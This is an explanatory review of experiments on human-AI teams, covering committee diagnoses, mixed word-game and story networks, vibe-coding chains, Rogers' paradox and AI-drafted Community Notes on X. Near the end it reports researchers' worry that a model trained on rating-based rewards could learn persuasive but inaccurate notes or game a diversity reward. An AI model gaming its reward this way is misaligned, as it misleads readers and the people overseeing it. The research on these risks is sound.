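People can also combine answers without weighting them. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In the earlier example, where the moderation team got 76 of 100 reports right, the reviewer and the model were both right on 56, only the reviewer on 14 and only the model on 24. A second reviewer who is also right 70% of the time, independently of the others, would on average choose the right answer on 9.8 of the 14 and 16.8 of the 24. Adding these to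 the 56 gives 82.6 correct decisions, a synergy of 2.6 points over the model's 80.

When Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure with judgements that people had made unaided, it was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Some of that gain comes from extra labour, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. A fairer comparison would have added a second reviewer to AI advice for the same share of cases. When the AI was wrong in a disagreement, tiebreakers rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice, apparently because people often get the same cases wrong as the AI. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was usually right when it disagreed, and the tiebreakers backed it in 71% of those cases.

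### Letting results change the weights

Combining separate answers is aggregation, which becomes a feedback loop if results on earlier cases change the weights used to combine answers on later ones. In Zöller and colleagues' data, physicians saw the accepted diagnosis after each case, so they could learn individually, but the collective couldn't because its weights stayed fixed.

Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Network*, tested such a loop in groups of 12 people, without any AI. Over 20 rounds, participants estimated the correlation between two variables from scatter plots. Everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some people got clearer plots than others, and nobody knew whose plots were clearer. After round 10, the researchers reshuffled who got the clearer plots.

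In the first experiment, with 719 participants, some groups had fixed connections and others let each person choose up to three members to follow. Participants made a guess, saw the guesses of the people they followed, and could revise their own. Then they learned how everyone had done. Group error was 18% lower in the groups that could choose whom to follow than in those with fixed connections. It was 40% lower in the last five rounds before the reshuffle and the last five after it, when the groups had had time to adapt.

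In the second experiment, with 702 participants, all the connected groups could choose whom to follow, but they received different feedback. Groups in which people saw everyone's results had a 16% lower error than groups in which people saw only their own, or 29% lower once they had adapted. Groups that saw no results didn't improve over the rounds. To benefit from choosing whom to follow, people therefore also needed to know who was performing well.

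Two changes seem to explain the gains. People switched to following accurate members, and switched again after the reshuffle. Accurate members were also less likely to give up their own estimates, so those estimates kept more influence. But relying on the best member alone would have been a mistake. Averaging the best six or so of a group's 12 members gave a more accurate and more stable result than averaging all 12. Averaging fewer made the result less stable and eventually less accurate, because fewer errors cancelled out.

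A mixed group could shift weight between its people and its AI in the same way, though these experiments can't show how well that would work. The feedback was also unusually good, since participants got the true answer seconds after guessing. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit shrank as the feedback became noisier, until the groups did no better than a crowd of independent people. The moderation company would have a worse problem because it has no true answers. If it scores reviewers by how often they match the team's final decisions, it may give the most weight to those who agree with the model.

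Concentrating influence doesn't always help either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four datasets with 2,885 people. They found that whether influence helps a crowd depends on both the structure of the network and how people's initial estimates are distributed.

### Members who learn

Changing how much weight each member gets makes better use of the members a collective already has. Learning can make the members more accurate, and people who know more can give better corrections. But learning can also make members more alike, so the collective may gain less from it than its members do individually.

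An experiment by He and colleagues measured both effects. All 336 trainees attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then diagnosed 30 scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive AI assistance in the workshop, during diagnosis, in both or in neither. In the workshop, the AI outlined each nodule and showed its probability of malignancy and measurements such as volume.

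The researchers formed every possible committee of three within each condition and took the majority diagnosis. For comparison, they calculated how accurate the committees would be if errors were independent, in which case three members who are each right with probability *p* would reach the right majority with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The table's last column shows how many of the other 83 trainees in a condition made the same mistake, on average.

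| AI assistance | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors | Gap (points) | Others sharing an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 | 47.1 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 | 25.7 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 | 21.2 |

Trainees who had the AI only in the workshop scored 3.2 points higher on their own afterwards. Their committees gained 2.8 points and fell further short of the accuracy they would have reached if members' errors had been independent. That shortfall is a better measure than the number of shared errors, which fell in every condition with AI partly because people made fewer errors overall. AI assistance during diagnosis raised individual accuracy by 7.7 points and committee accuracy by 12.1.

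Trainees who consulted the same AI made less similar errors because it removed many mistakes they would otherwise have shared. Trainees without AI were far from independent. They had attended the same lecture, struggled with the same difficult scans, and diagnosed cancer too readily, so their committees called 41.5% of benign nodules malignant. AI assistance during diagnosis cut this to 13.2%. But the share of cancers that committees missed rose from 17.5% to 21.6%, which accuracy alone doesn't show. With AI in both phases, the share fell to 9.1%.

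He and colleagues suspect that the AI workshop taught everyone the same approach, whereas using the AI case by case let people refine their own. However, they didn't measure how the trainees reasoned.

Learning also improved the trainees' corrections. Those who had used the AI in the workshop overrode 15.5% of its correct verdicts, compared with 22.8% among those who hadn't, and caught about the same share of its errors. That raised the ratio of errors caught to correct verdicts overridden, each measured as a percentage, from 2.9 to 4.2, still short of the 5 they needed to match the AI. Individually they scored 81.3%, below the AI's 83.3%, but their committees beat it with 88.8%. With only 30 scans, however, one scan changes the AI's score by more than three points.

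A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, tested whether the benefit lasted without the AI. One group had AI assistance on the first 15 scans but not on the last 15. On the last 15, it scored 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for a group that had never had the AI. Its committees scored 93.2%, compared with 82.1%, and their gap was half as large. So the trainees didn't become dependent on the AI, at least within this short experiment. Several conditions encouraged them to think for themselves: they were novices with a lot to learn, the scan stayed visible throughout, and the top 3% won a cash prize. They were also learning from an accurate AI, and trainees could learn a biased AI's errors in the same way.

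### How often combinations beat their best member

On average, however, human-AI combinations have performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, the shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Roughly this pattern follows from the correction arithmetic, since a stronger AI leaves people fewer errors to fix and more right answers to overturn. Results also varied by task. Combinations lost 0.27 in decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 in creative tasks such as writing, though the gain rests on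 only 34 results and isn't clearly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with people supplying the ideas and the AI doing the routine parts.

Most of the AI in these experiments is now old, but Vaccaro and colleagues found an even larger average shortfall in their 2026 update on generative AI. They also found more synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped. The newer result is only a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

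These averages are good evidence that showing people an AI's answer and letting them decide usually doesn't produce synergy, but they are much weaker evidence about the other mechanisms. In over 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis hardly covers procedures that combine separate answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that synergy is well documented for such procedures.

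A re-analysis of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis shows that participants had little chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and did not tell participants whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which people were told the outcomes. Synergy averaged 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the others, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

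The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Synergy averaged 0.30 when people saw explanations and learned the outcomes, and −0.31 when they saw explanations alone. Perhaps people can only learn which explanations to trust if they find out which answers were right. But the positive figure is uncertain and comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies randomly varied whether people learned the outcomes. Only three of the ten studies tracked how people's use of the AI changed between trials.

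## Do mixed groups of people and AI do better over repeated rounds?

In some experiments with repeated rounds, mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI. In others they did worse than people alone, mostly because of how the members divided the work. In all of these experiments, each member starts from the previous member's output, so each contribution is feedback for the next. Only the shared work changes, not the models' parameters.

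### Guessing a hidden word

Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, asked groups to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "satellite". After each guess, players saw a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word's. A correct guess earned about 202 points, but players didn't know the maximum, so they had a reason to keep searching.

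Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. A new player took over in each round and saw the best earlier guess with its score. The human-only groups drew on 210 people, and the AI-only groups consisted of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. In the mixed groups, each round was randomly assigned to a person or Gemini, so people and Gemini each played about five rounds per game. Another 179 people played all ten rounds alone. Each condition had roughly 200 games, spread over ten target words.

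Mixed groups scored highest, with 87.8 points, and AI-only groups scored lowest, with 65.3. Each figure is the best score reached up to each round, averaged over all rounds and games. People in groups also did better than people playing alone.

This average is higher for groups that improve early. The mixed groups led in the early and middle rounds, but the human-only groups improved sharply around rounds 7 and 8 and had caught up by rounds 9 and 10. If only the final guess matters, the AI mainly saved labour, since the mixed groups reached a similar result with about half as many human rounds.

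The AI-only groups levelled off after round 5 because Gemini kept searching near the hint even when the hint was poor. Gemini searched near the hint in 99% of rounds, based on another language model's classification of the strategies. In one set of games, Gemini's guesses for "compass" clustered around musical instruments. People searched more widely when the hint had a low score than when it had a high one.

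Gemini did much better in mixed groups than among copies of itself, while people scored about the same in both kinds of group. Since the model and its instructions were the same in both, the improvement must have come from the hints that people left it.

Mixing two AI models helped less than mixing people with AI. Li and colleagues formed groups of half Gemini and half GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. These scored 72.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone and 64.1 for GPT-5.1 alone. Their lead over Gemini alone was about a third of the 22.5-point lead that the human-AI groups had. Making Gemini's output more random produced slightly more varied words but no better scores. Giving it the full history of guesses, or written advice from earlier players, didn't help either.

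The statistical tests seem to treat every round as a separate observation, although rounds in the same game build on each other. This would make the results look more certain than they are. The 15-point lead over the two-model groups is large but is based on only ten words.

### Stories and opinions on a grid

In the word game, the software always passed on the best guess, but groups usually have to decide for themselves what to keep. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which groups did this. Every position in a five-by-five grid started with the same story, about a man called John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, a new person or GPT-4o picked a story from the neighbouring positions and elaborated on it. The experiment involved 879 people.

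Other people then rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5. The mixed network averaged 2.33, below both the human-only network (2.48) and the AI-only network (3.57). It did better on diversity, measured by how little vocabulary the stories shared. The mixed network started low and ended highest, while the AI-only network started as the most diverse but drifted towards cosmic themes and became more uniform. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o dropped them in favour of new material.

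Judging by the number of contributions, each condition had only one network, so chance could have strongly affected the results. Some of the diversity may also be an artefact of pooling stories by people and AI, which would differ even if neither group influenced the other.

*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a larger follow-up with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, partly answers this objection. People in mixed networks wrote more varied stories than people in human-only ones, a result that pooling two kinds of author can't produce. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the mixed networks also combined high creativity with the highest diversity. Networks that mixed GPT and Claude models got part of the benefit, much like the two-model groups in the word game.

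On a similar grid, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, studied opinions on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Over eight rounds, participants picked the statement their neighbours would most likely agree with and revised it to fit the group's views. The researchers coded each statement as 1 (yes), −1 (no) or 0 (neutral or both) and measured polarisation as the variance, which started near 1 and fell to 0.45 in the human-only network and 0.20 in the mixed one. In 21 networks of xAI's Grok-4-Fast, it fell to 0.36 on average.

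Gaubert and colleagues call these results preliminary, and ran the human-only and mixed networks only once each. The confidence interval around the AI-only average implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between single AI-only runs. If human and mixed networks vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between two runs could easily be chance. More agreement also doesn't in itself make a group more accurate. Statements that denied the link disappeared from the mixed network, which improved accuracy only if the link is real.

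### Who leads and who selects

The clearest evidence on dividing the work comes from *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026). In vibe coding, people describe what they want in ordinary language and an AI writes the code. In this study, the goal was to write code that reproduced a picture of an animal. In each of 15 rounds, a selector chose the better of the last two drawings and an instructor explained how to improve it. OpenAI's GPT-5 always wrote the code. Other people rated how closely each drawing resembled the original.

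Chains led by people and chains led by GPT-5 started at about the same level. Over the rounds, ratings rose by up to 23.4% when people filled both roles and fell when GPT-5 filled both. Ten people who worked through whole chains alone did about as well as chains of different people, so the improvement came from human guidance rather than from working as a group.

Chains that mixed human and AI leaders at random scored lower than human-led chains. In the last three rounds, human-led chains scored 2.70 and AI-led chains 1.68. Mixed chains scored 2.23 when the AI led a quarter of the rounds, 2.02 when it led half, and 1.85 when it led three quarters. Having the AI lead a quarter of the rounds therefore removed nearly half of the human advantage. None of the mixed chains improved over time. Hu and colleagues suggest that the AI's instructions changed the drawings in ways that later human input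 couldn't fully reverse.

Giving each member a fixed role worked much better:

| Instructor | Selector | Score in rounds 13–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | AI | 2.88 |
| Person | Person | 2.70 |
| AI | Person | 2.27 |
| Person | None (the newest drawing always stays) | 2.26 |
| AI | AI | 1.68 |

The difference between the top two rows could be chance, but it suggests that people can let the AI select drawings without losing quality. This is surprising, because GPT-5 was a poor judge when the researchers asked it to rate drawings. It gave human-led and AI-led drawings similar ratings, and in early rounds it rated the AI-led ones higher. It may have helped that GPT-5 was stricter than human selectors with human instructors' work, accepting 38% of new drawings compared with their 66%.

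The AI's instructions averaged 755 words, compared with 18 for people's, but limiting the AI to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help. People mostly wrote what to change, while the AI described what the picture should look like.

### Variety and selection

A simple model shows how selection and new ideas depend on each other. Suppose a share *q* of new versions are better than the old one, and the selector picks the better version with probability *s*. If every improvement adds one point and every setback costs one, the expected change per round is

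*qs* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) = *q* + *s* − 1

If 30% of new versions are improvements and the selector is right 80% of the time, the work gains 0.1 points per round on average. If the selector is right only 60% of the time, the work loses 0.1 points per round. In the word game, the software never chose wrongly, so the selector's accuracy, *s*, was 1 and a wild guess used up only a turn. In the drawing task, a bad change could survive and become the starting point for the next change.

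The model only describes a single moment, because *q* falls as the easy improvements run out. If all members search in the same place, *q* falls sooner. A different kind of member can help by finding improvements the others miss, as long as the group keeps them. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, describe this as a cycle of variation, selection and retention, and argue that how well the cycle works depends largely on the group's composition.

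Whether people or AI bring the variety depends on the task. In the word game, people explored and Gemini refined, but in the story networks, GPT-4o invented and people preserved. In another experiment that Youngblood and colleagues review, three AI agents joined a founding generation of players and introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 in 600 people found alone. The strategy spread and survived through four later generations made up only of people.

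Even random moves can supply useful variety. *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) studied a game in which each player in a network sees only their neighbours and must choose a colour that none of them has. Suppose four players in a row can pick red or blue and currently have red, blue, blue, red. The two in the middle clash, but if either one switches, they clash with their other neighbour instead. The group can solve this if the first player switches to blue, which temporarily adds a clash, and the second then switches to red. The first player has no reason to switch, but might do so by accident.

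Shirado and Christakis ran this game with 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions. Some networks included three simple bots. Bots that made occasional random moves from central positions shortened the median time to a solution by 55.6%. Noisier or more peripheral bots didn't help in the same way. People with no direct connection to a bot also benefited, because the bots changed how people played with one another.

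In a commentary, Gächter suggests using the same approach to find the right amount and location of noise in other networks. A later word game shows why this needs testing case by case. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) sometimes added two bots to groups of 15 people. Each bot relayed a word from one part of the network to another. Bots that relayed the most unusual word or a random one didn't help. Bots that relayed the word most similar to the others helped, but only in easier games with few misleading high scores, and the effect was barely distinguishable from chance. Fifteen people may already have had enough variety, whereas Li and colleagues' AI-only groups had too little.

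### Rogers' paradox

All of these experiments gave people a job to do. Outside the laboratory, people can often skip the search and copy the AI's answer, and if too many do so, the group gathers less new information. In 1988, Alan Rogers found in a model of a changing world that although copying others takes less effort than learning directly, it doesn't make a population more successful in the long run, a result known as Rogers' paradox. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI to the model.

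In one simulation, 1,000 people need to know the best behaviour for the current state of their world, and that state has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Learning the behaviour independently works about 63% of the time, after allowing for the penalty attached to learning this way. Copying the AI carries no penalty, but the AI provides only the population's average knowledge from one step earlier. People with the right behaviour survive more often, and newcomers adopt the survivors' way of learning, so the more successful way spreads.

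Let *x* be the share of people who learn independently, *L* their success rate and *C* the success rate of those who copy. The average success rate is

*xL* + (1 − *x*)*C*

As long as *C* is higher than *L*, more people copy, so fewer gather new information, the AI's knowledge becomes less accurate, and *C* falls. The shift stops when *C* equals *L*. The average is then also *L*, whatever the value of *x*, so the population is exactly as successful as if nobody could copy. In the simulations, this result held even when copying the AI had a greater advantage over copying another person.

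Mixed groups do better over repeated rounds when people check the AI's answers. In one strategy, people try the AI's answer first and learn independently only if it is wrong. If each method works 60% of the time, both fail in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, so the success rate is 84%. Collins and colleagues found that this strategy raised long-run success, though less so when the world changed quickly. The strategy assumes that people always notice a wrong answer, but in experiments on AI advice they often don't. Blocking the AI whenever its answers were worse than independent learning reduced reliance on it but didn't change long-run success.

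In another version, each use of the AI made a person 10% worse at learning independently, so seven uses more than halved this ability. Long-run success then fell below what checking had achieved without this loss of skill. When people could also copy other people, which carried a larger penalty than using the AI but no loss of skill, they gradually stopped using the AI and the population did well again.

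The paradox depends on the simulations' assumptions that everyone gravitates to what works best for them individually and that a copied behaviour is never better than the original. In the word game and the drawing chains, the next member could improve on what they received, so copying helped the group build on earlier work. An AI that gathers its own information can also prevent the paradox. In the simulations, this helped if the AI learned efficiently and reliably. If it often drew wrong conclusions, it harmed the population unless people checked its answers.

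### From short games to real work

These experiments lasted between 8 and 25 rounds, too few to show lasting changes in reliance or skill, and most people took part in a given chain or network only briefly. Neither Li and colleagues nor Gaubert and colleagues told participants that some contributions came from AI. People in a real team would usually know, and Youngblood and colleagues cite evidence that believing a partner is an AI can by itself make people conform more.

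The word game also had an exact score, and even the drawing task had an original to compare with. The moderation team has neither. If its reviewers passed the guidelines from one to the next, each trying to improve the wording, the selector would choose the wrong version more often, and the same supply of new ideas could make the guidelines worse.

Newer models have since overtaken all of the AI models, and it's hard to guess in which direction this would change the results. GPT-5.1 did no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in the word game. But in the drawing task, chains led by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 2.25, closing more than half of the gap between GPT-5 and people. Those chains no longer got worse over the rounds, but they didn't improve either.

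The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Nori Jacoby of Cornell University co-authored the studies of the word game, the 2025 story networks, the drawing chains and the opinion experiment, and all four used the same software. Other teams have not yet reproduced the results with their own tasks and methods.

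## What happened when people could correct AI-drafted fact-checks on X?

Unlike the word game and the drawing task, fact-checking on the social network X has no target to measure each attempt against. X publishes a fact-check only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since February 2026, these volunteers have also been able to correct drafts written by an AI. Revised drafts scored higher than first drafts, but X published hardly any of them, and it's unclear how much the corrections affected either result.

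In Community Notes, which X launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, volunteers called contributors write short notes with sources on posts they consider misleading, and rate each other's notes. In 2025, X let outside developers add AI bots that write notes, which people rate in the same way. Collaborative Notes, added in 2026, also lets contributors suggest changes to an AI's draft, which the AI can then revise.

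### From request to published note

At first, only contributors with "top writer" status could start a collaborative note, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the drafting process. When such a contributor flags a post, the language model Grok drafts a note based on the post, its replies, any images or video, and any existing notes. Automatic checks reject drafts that contain spam, aren't in English or that a language model rates as inaccurate. The system can make up to ten attempts to produce a draft that passes.

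Contributors then rate the draft as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add a written suggestion. An algorithm can score the draft once it has five ratings. If the algorithm scores it as helpful, it appears publicly under the post. If it is scored as unhelpful, it isn't shown, and drafts with neither result wait for more ratings.

Whether Grok writes a new version depends on whether the story has changed, whether any suggestions are worth including, and whether the new text would differ enough from the old. The system readily replaces unhelpful notes but replaces helpful ones only for a strong reason. Each new version counts as a separate note, so it starts without ratings. Contributors find out whether Grok used their suggestion. The note's status locks after two weeks without changes.

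These steps change the note but not Grok's parameters. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, told Engadget that the feature could also make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback", which would be a second, slower feedback loop.

### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

With a majority vote, the larger political camp among the raters could decide which notes appear. Community Notes instead uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula:

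predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater term measures how generous a person's ratings are. The algorithm infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics, though on X the viewpoints largely match left and right. The note term is the approval that viewpoints can't explain, and it is the note's helpfulness score.

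Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, and two raters have viewpoints of +1 and −1 and rater terms of 0. If only the first rater finds a note helpful, the ratings are 1 and 0, so

0.2 + *n* + *v* = 1

0.2 + *n* − *v* = 0

where *n* is the note term and *v* the note's viewpoint. Solving these gives *n* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.5. If both raters find the note helpful, *n* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.

A simple average would rank these two notes in the same order. The bridging algorithm only makes a difference when one side outnumbers the other. If nine raters with a viewpoint of +1 find a note helpful and one with −1 doesn't, the average rating is 0.9, but the note term is still 0.3.

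The real algorithm adds regularisation, a penalty that pulls the note term towards zero unless enough ratings support it. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, point out that this lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. If *k* raters whose viewpoints cancel out all find a note helpful, the note term in the example becomes

0.8 × *k*/(*k* + *λ*)

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. With *λ* at 5, a value chosen only for illustration, unanimous approval earns a score of 0.40 from 5 raters, 0.56 from 12 and 0.66 from 23.

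X long required a score of about 0.40 for a note to become public. It has since changed the algorithm, and a high score isn't always enough. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study from the R Street Institute, describes an extra filter that holds back notes supported mostly by one side.

### What contributors suggested

De and colleagues collected every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026. The dataset contains 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 pieces of feedback. Nearly all of the feedback was ratings, and only about 10,500 pieces, roughly one per post, were written suggestions.

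Contributors challenged a claim in about 40% of the suggestions. Another 21% were about Community Notes policy, and often just said "Note not needed". About 16% asked for more context, 7% criticised sources, and 5% objected to AI writing notes at all. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing anyone could check, but some were specific. One contributor pointed out that a video was from October 2024, not 2026, and named the person who first posted it.

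Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the edits to wording or format, but only 4% of the objections to AI and 1.2% of the value judgements. De and colleagues write in their abstract that factual corrections and added context were the most likely to be adopted, which seems inconsistent with their detailed results. They also used a Grok model to identify which suggestions Grok had adopted, so the exact shares are uncertain.

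People who gave feedback on collaborative notes averaged 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes. They were also more polarised, and 83% had already earned the right to write notes themselves. The feature was meant to make taking part easier, since suggesting an edit takes less work than writing a note, but in its first three months it mostly attracted experienced contributors.

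### Did revision improve the notes?

On average, both the last version of a note and its best version scored significantly higher than the first. Notes rarely improved steadily, and many got worse in one revision and better in the next. Notes with seven or more versions gained more than those with two or three.

De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes the notes more helpful. This is plausible, since a note with a wrong date surely improves when someone corrects the date. But nobody assigned feedback at random, so the scores could have risen for other reasons.

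Choosing the best of several noisy scores produces an apparent gain even if the notes don't improve. Suppose every version of a note is equally good, but chance varies the scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring version will then beat the first by an average of 0.06 with two versions, 0.12 with five and 0.14 with seven, so longer chains would appear to improve more.

Comparing the first version with the last can still overstate the improvement. The system readily replaces unhelpful notes and mostly leaves helpful ones alone, so a draft that scored badly by chance is likely to be replaced, and revision tends to stop after a score that is high by chance. De and colleagues found that for every 0.1 points lower a version scored, the next one gained 0.067 points more. They attribute this to worse notes having more room to improve, but noisy scores would create the same pattern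 even if the notes didn't improve.

Grok also gets another attempt at the note, sometimes with newer information about the story, so some notes would probably have improved without any suggestions. De and colleagues compared different kinds of suggestions, using 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. Adopting a challenge to a claim was associated with an extra gain of 0.085 in score. Policy comments such as "Note not needed" were associated with an extra gain of 0.086, though it's hard to see how that advice would improve a note's text. Suggestions from very active raters were associated with gains 0.037 larger, and those from raters with extreme viewpoints with gains 0.034 smaller. Because all 285 revisions used a suggestion, this comparison doesn't measure how much notes would have improved without one.

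A convincing test would have Grok ignore the suggestions in a random half of the revisions, and have the same people rate the old and new versions without knowing which was which. At present, mostly different people rate each version. When a post had at least two versions, only 40.9% of the first version's raters came back to rate the second, and by the fifth version, 21.7% remained.

### Why so few notes became public

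Collaborative notes became public much less often than the other two kinds, and they had far fewer raters, even counting everyone who rated any version:

| | Collaborative | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of notes that became public | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |
| Average number of raters | 25.7 | 33.1 | 75.6 |

De and colleagues don't say whether the 1.8% counts every version of a note or only the best one. If it counts every version, the drafts that Grok later replaced make the figure lower. But even then, only about 345 versions succeeded, so at most 3.3% of the posts got a public collaborative note.

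A shortage of ratings probably explains much of the gap. Each version needs five ratings before the algorithm can score it, and about half of the collaborative notes had no more than five raters across all their versions. Every revision also restarts the count, so the feedback loop meant to improve a note delays its publication.

A field trial by Li and Bakker offers a rough way to test this explanation. They compared 1,614 notes that their AI writer submitted on X between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. The AI's notes became public less often (13.1%) than the human notes (18.0%). But AI writers only get access to a post after enough users have flagged it, so the AI's notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note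 on a post.

This left about eight ratings per note, and the share that would have become public fell to 2.4% for the AI's notes and 1.9% for people's. Ordinary notes rarely pass with so few ratings either, so the collaborative notes' 1.8% rate doesn't necessarily mean they were bad. The comparison is loose, since the recalculation also left out many notes and the average collaborative note had more than eight raters, but it shows that the number of ratings strongly affects the result.

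It can't be the whole explanation, though. In De and colleagues' data, AI-written notes had about half as many raters as human-written ones and still became public more often. R Street Institute found the same lead in an overlapping period. Among notes with enough ratings for a verdict, it found that 88.8% of AI-written notes and 68.5% of human-written ones succeeded.

On 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes, no other human or AI had proposed a note. These posts may have been harder to check, seen by fewer people, or not in need of a note. Li and Bakker's AI writer declined to write notes for about 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for about another 6.9% because there wasn't enough evidence. A collaborative note starts with one contributor's request, so some of these notes may address posts that other writers had good reason to skip.

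De and colleagues see the feature as a complement to other notes, because 65.9% of the posts with a public collaborative note had no other public note. That gain in coverage is small. If at most 345 posts had a public collaborative note, the gain was at most about 230 posts in three months.

Nobody has compared collaborative notes with purely AI-written ones on the same posts, so it's unknown whether contributors' corrections produce synergy. The AI alone is a fairly strong baseline on this platform. In Li and Bakker's trial, when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note, 71.0% of comparisons were ties, the AI's note won 15.8% and the human's won 13.2%. The AI's advantage was about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 rating scale among centrist raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters also marked AI notes as unnecessary more often than human notes, partly because the AI sometimes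 took jokes and satire literally. A contributor who recognises a joke could help, but only if the system can drop a note instead of rewriting it.

### Training a model on the community's ratings

Contributors' ratings could also help train the model. In 2025, Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback, which follows the usual RLHF procedure with a different reward. A reward model predicts how different kinds of contributors would rate a note. The system then calculates the note term that these simulated ratings would produce, and training makes the model more likely to write notes with a high note term.

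This reward reduces the model's incentive to write notes that please only the majority. In the example with nine raters on one side and one on the other, winning over the tenth rater would raise the average rating only from 0.9 to 1, but it would raise the note term from 0.3 to 0.8.

The reward still measures agreement rather than truth, so a false note that both sides believe earns the full 0.8. Li and colleagues warn that models could learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, and that better models could argue convincingly for almost any claim. Field data provide little evidence about this risk because they mostly measure success by the same ratings. Li and Bakker found that their AI cited more reputable sources than people did, but a note can still misrepresent a reputable source.

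Maximising one score could also make notes more alike, as the model settles on a bland style that offends nobody. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding unusual styles and approaches. A model could presumably exploit that reward too, by writing notes that are different but no more useful.

They also worry that AI will write more notes than people can rate. R Street Institute calculated that it took 304 ratings to produce one public AI-written note, compared with 908 for a human-written one, so AI notes don't necessarily waste raters' time. The same calculation for collaborative notes gives between about 600 and 1,100 pieces of feedback, depending on what the 1.8% measures. Another worry is that people will stop writing notes, but that hadn't happened by March 2026. Human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew.

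There is little evidence on whether the proposed training works. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) gives its method the same name but uses citations of scientific papers as the community signal, not ratings of notes. *Better with Experience* (2026) describes an AI that writes health notes and reuses strategies from earlier corrections without changing its parameters. GPT-4.1 judged those notes, so the results don't show how X's contributors would have rated them.

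### Later changes on the platform

X already uses ratings to decide how much each AI writer contributes. Miller, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, describe a quota that depends on how often a bot's notes succeed. This resembles the experiments in which groups learned to follow their most accurate members, except that bots gain influence through raters' approval rather than accuracy. The system also has queues for retrying and revising notes, and filters to save raters' time. Miller and colleagues conclude from June 2026 data that AI notes add to human ones instead of replacing them.

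AI's share of the notes has grown quickly. In March 2026, bots wrote 12.7% of all new notes, according to the R Street Institute, and about 23% of the notes that became public, according to the news site Indicator. By May, the bots' share had reached 50%, according to an Indicator headline that attributed it to just eight bots.

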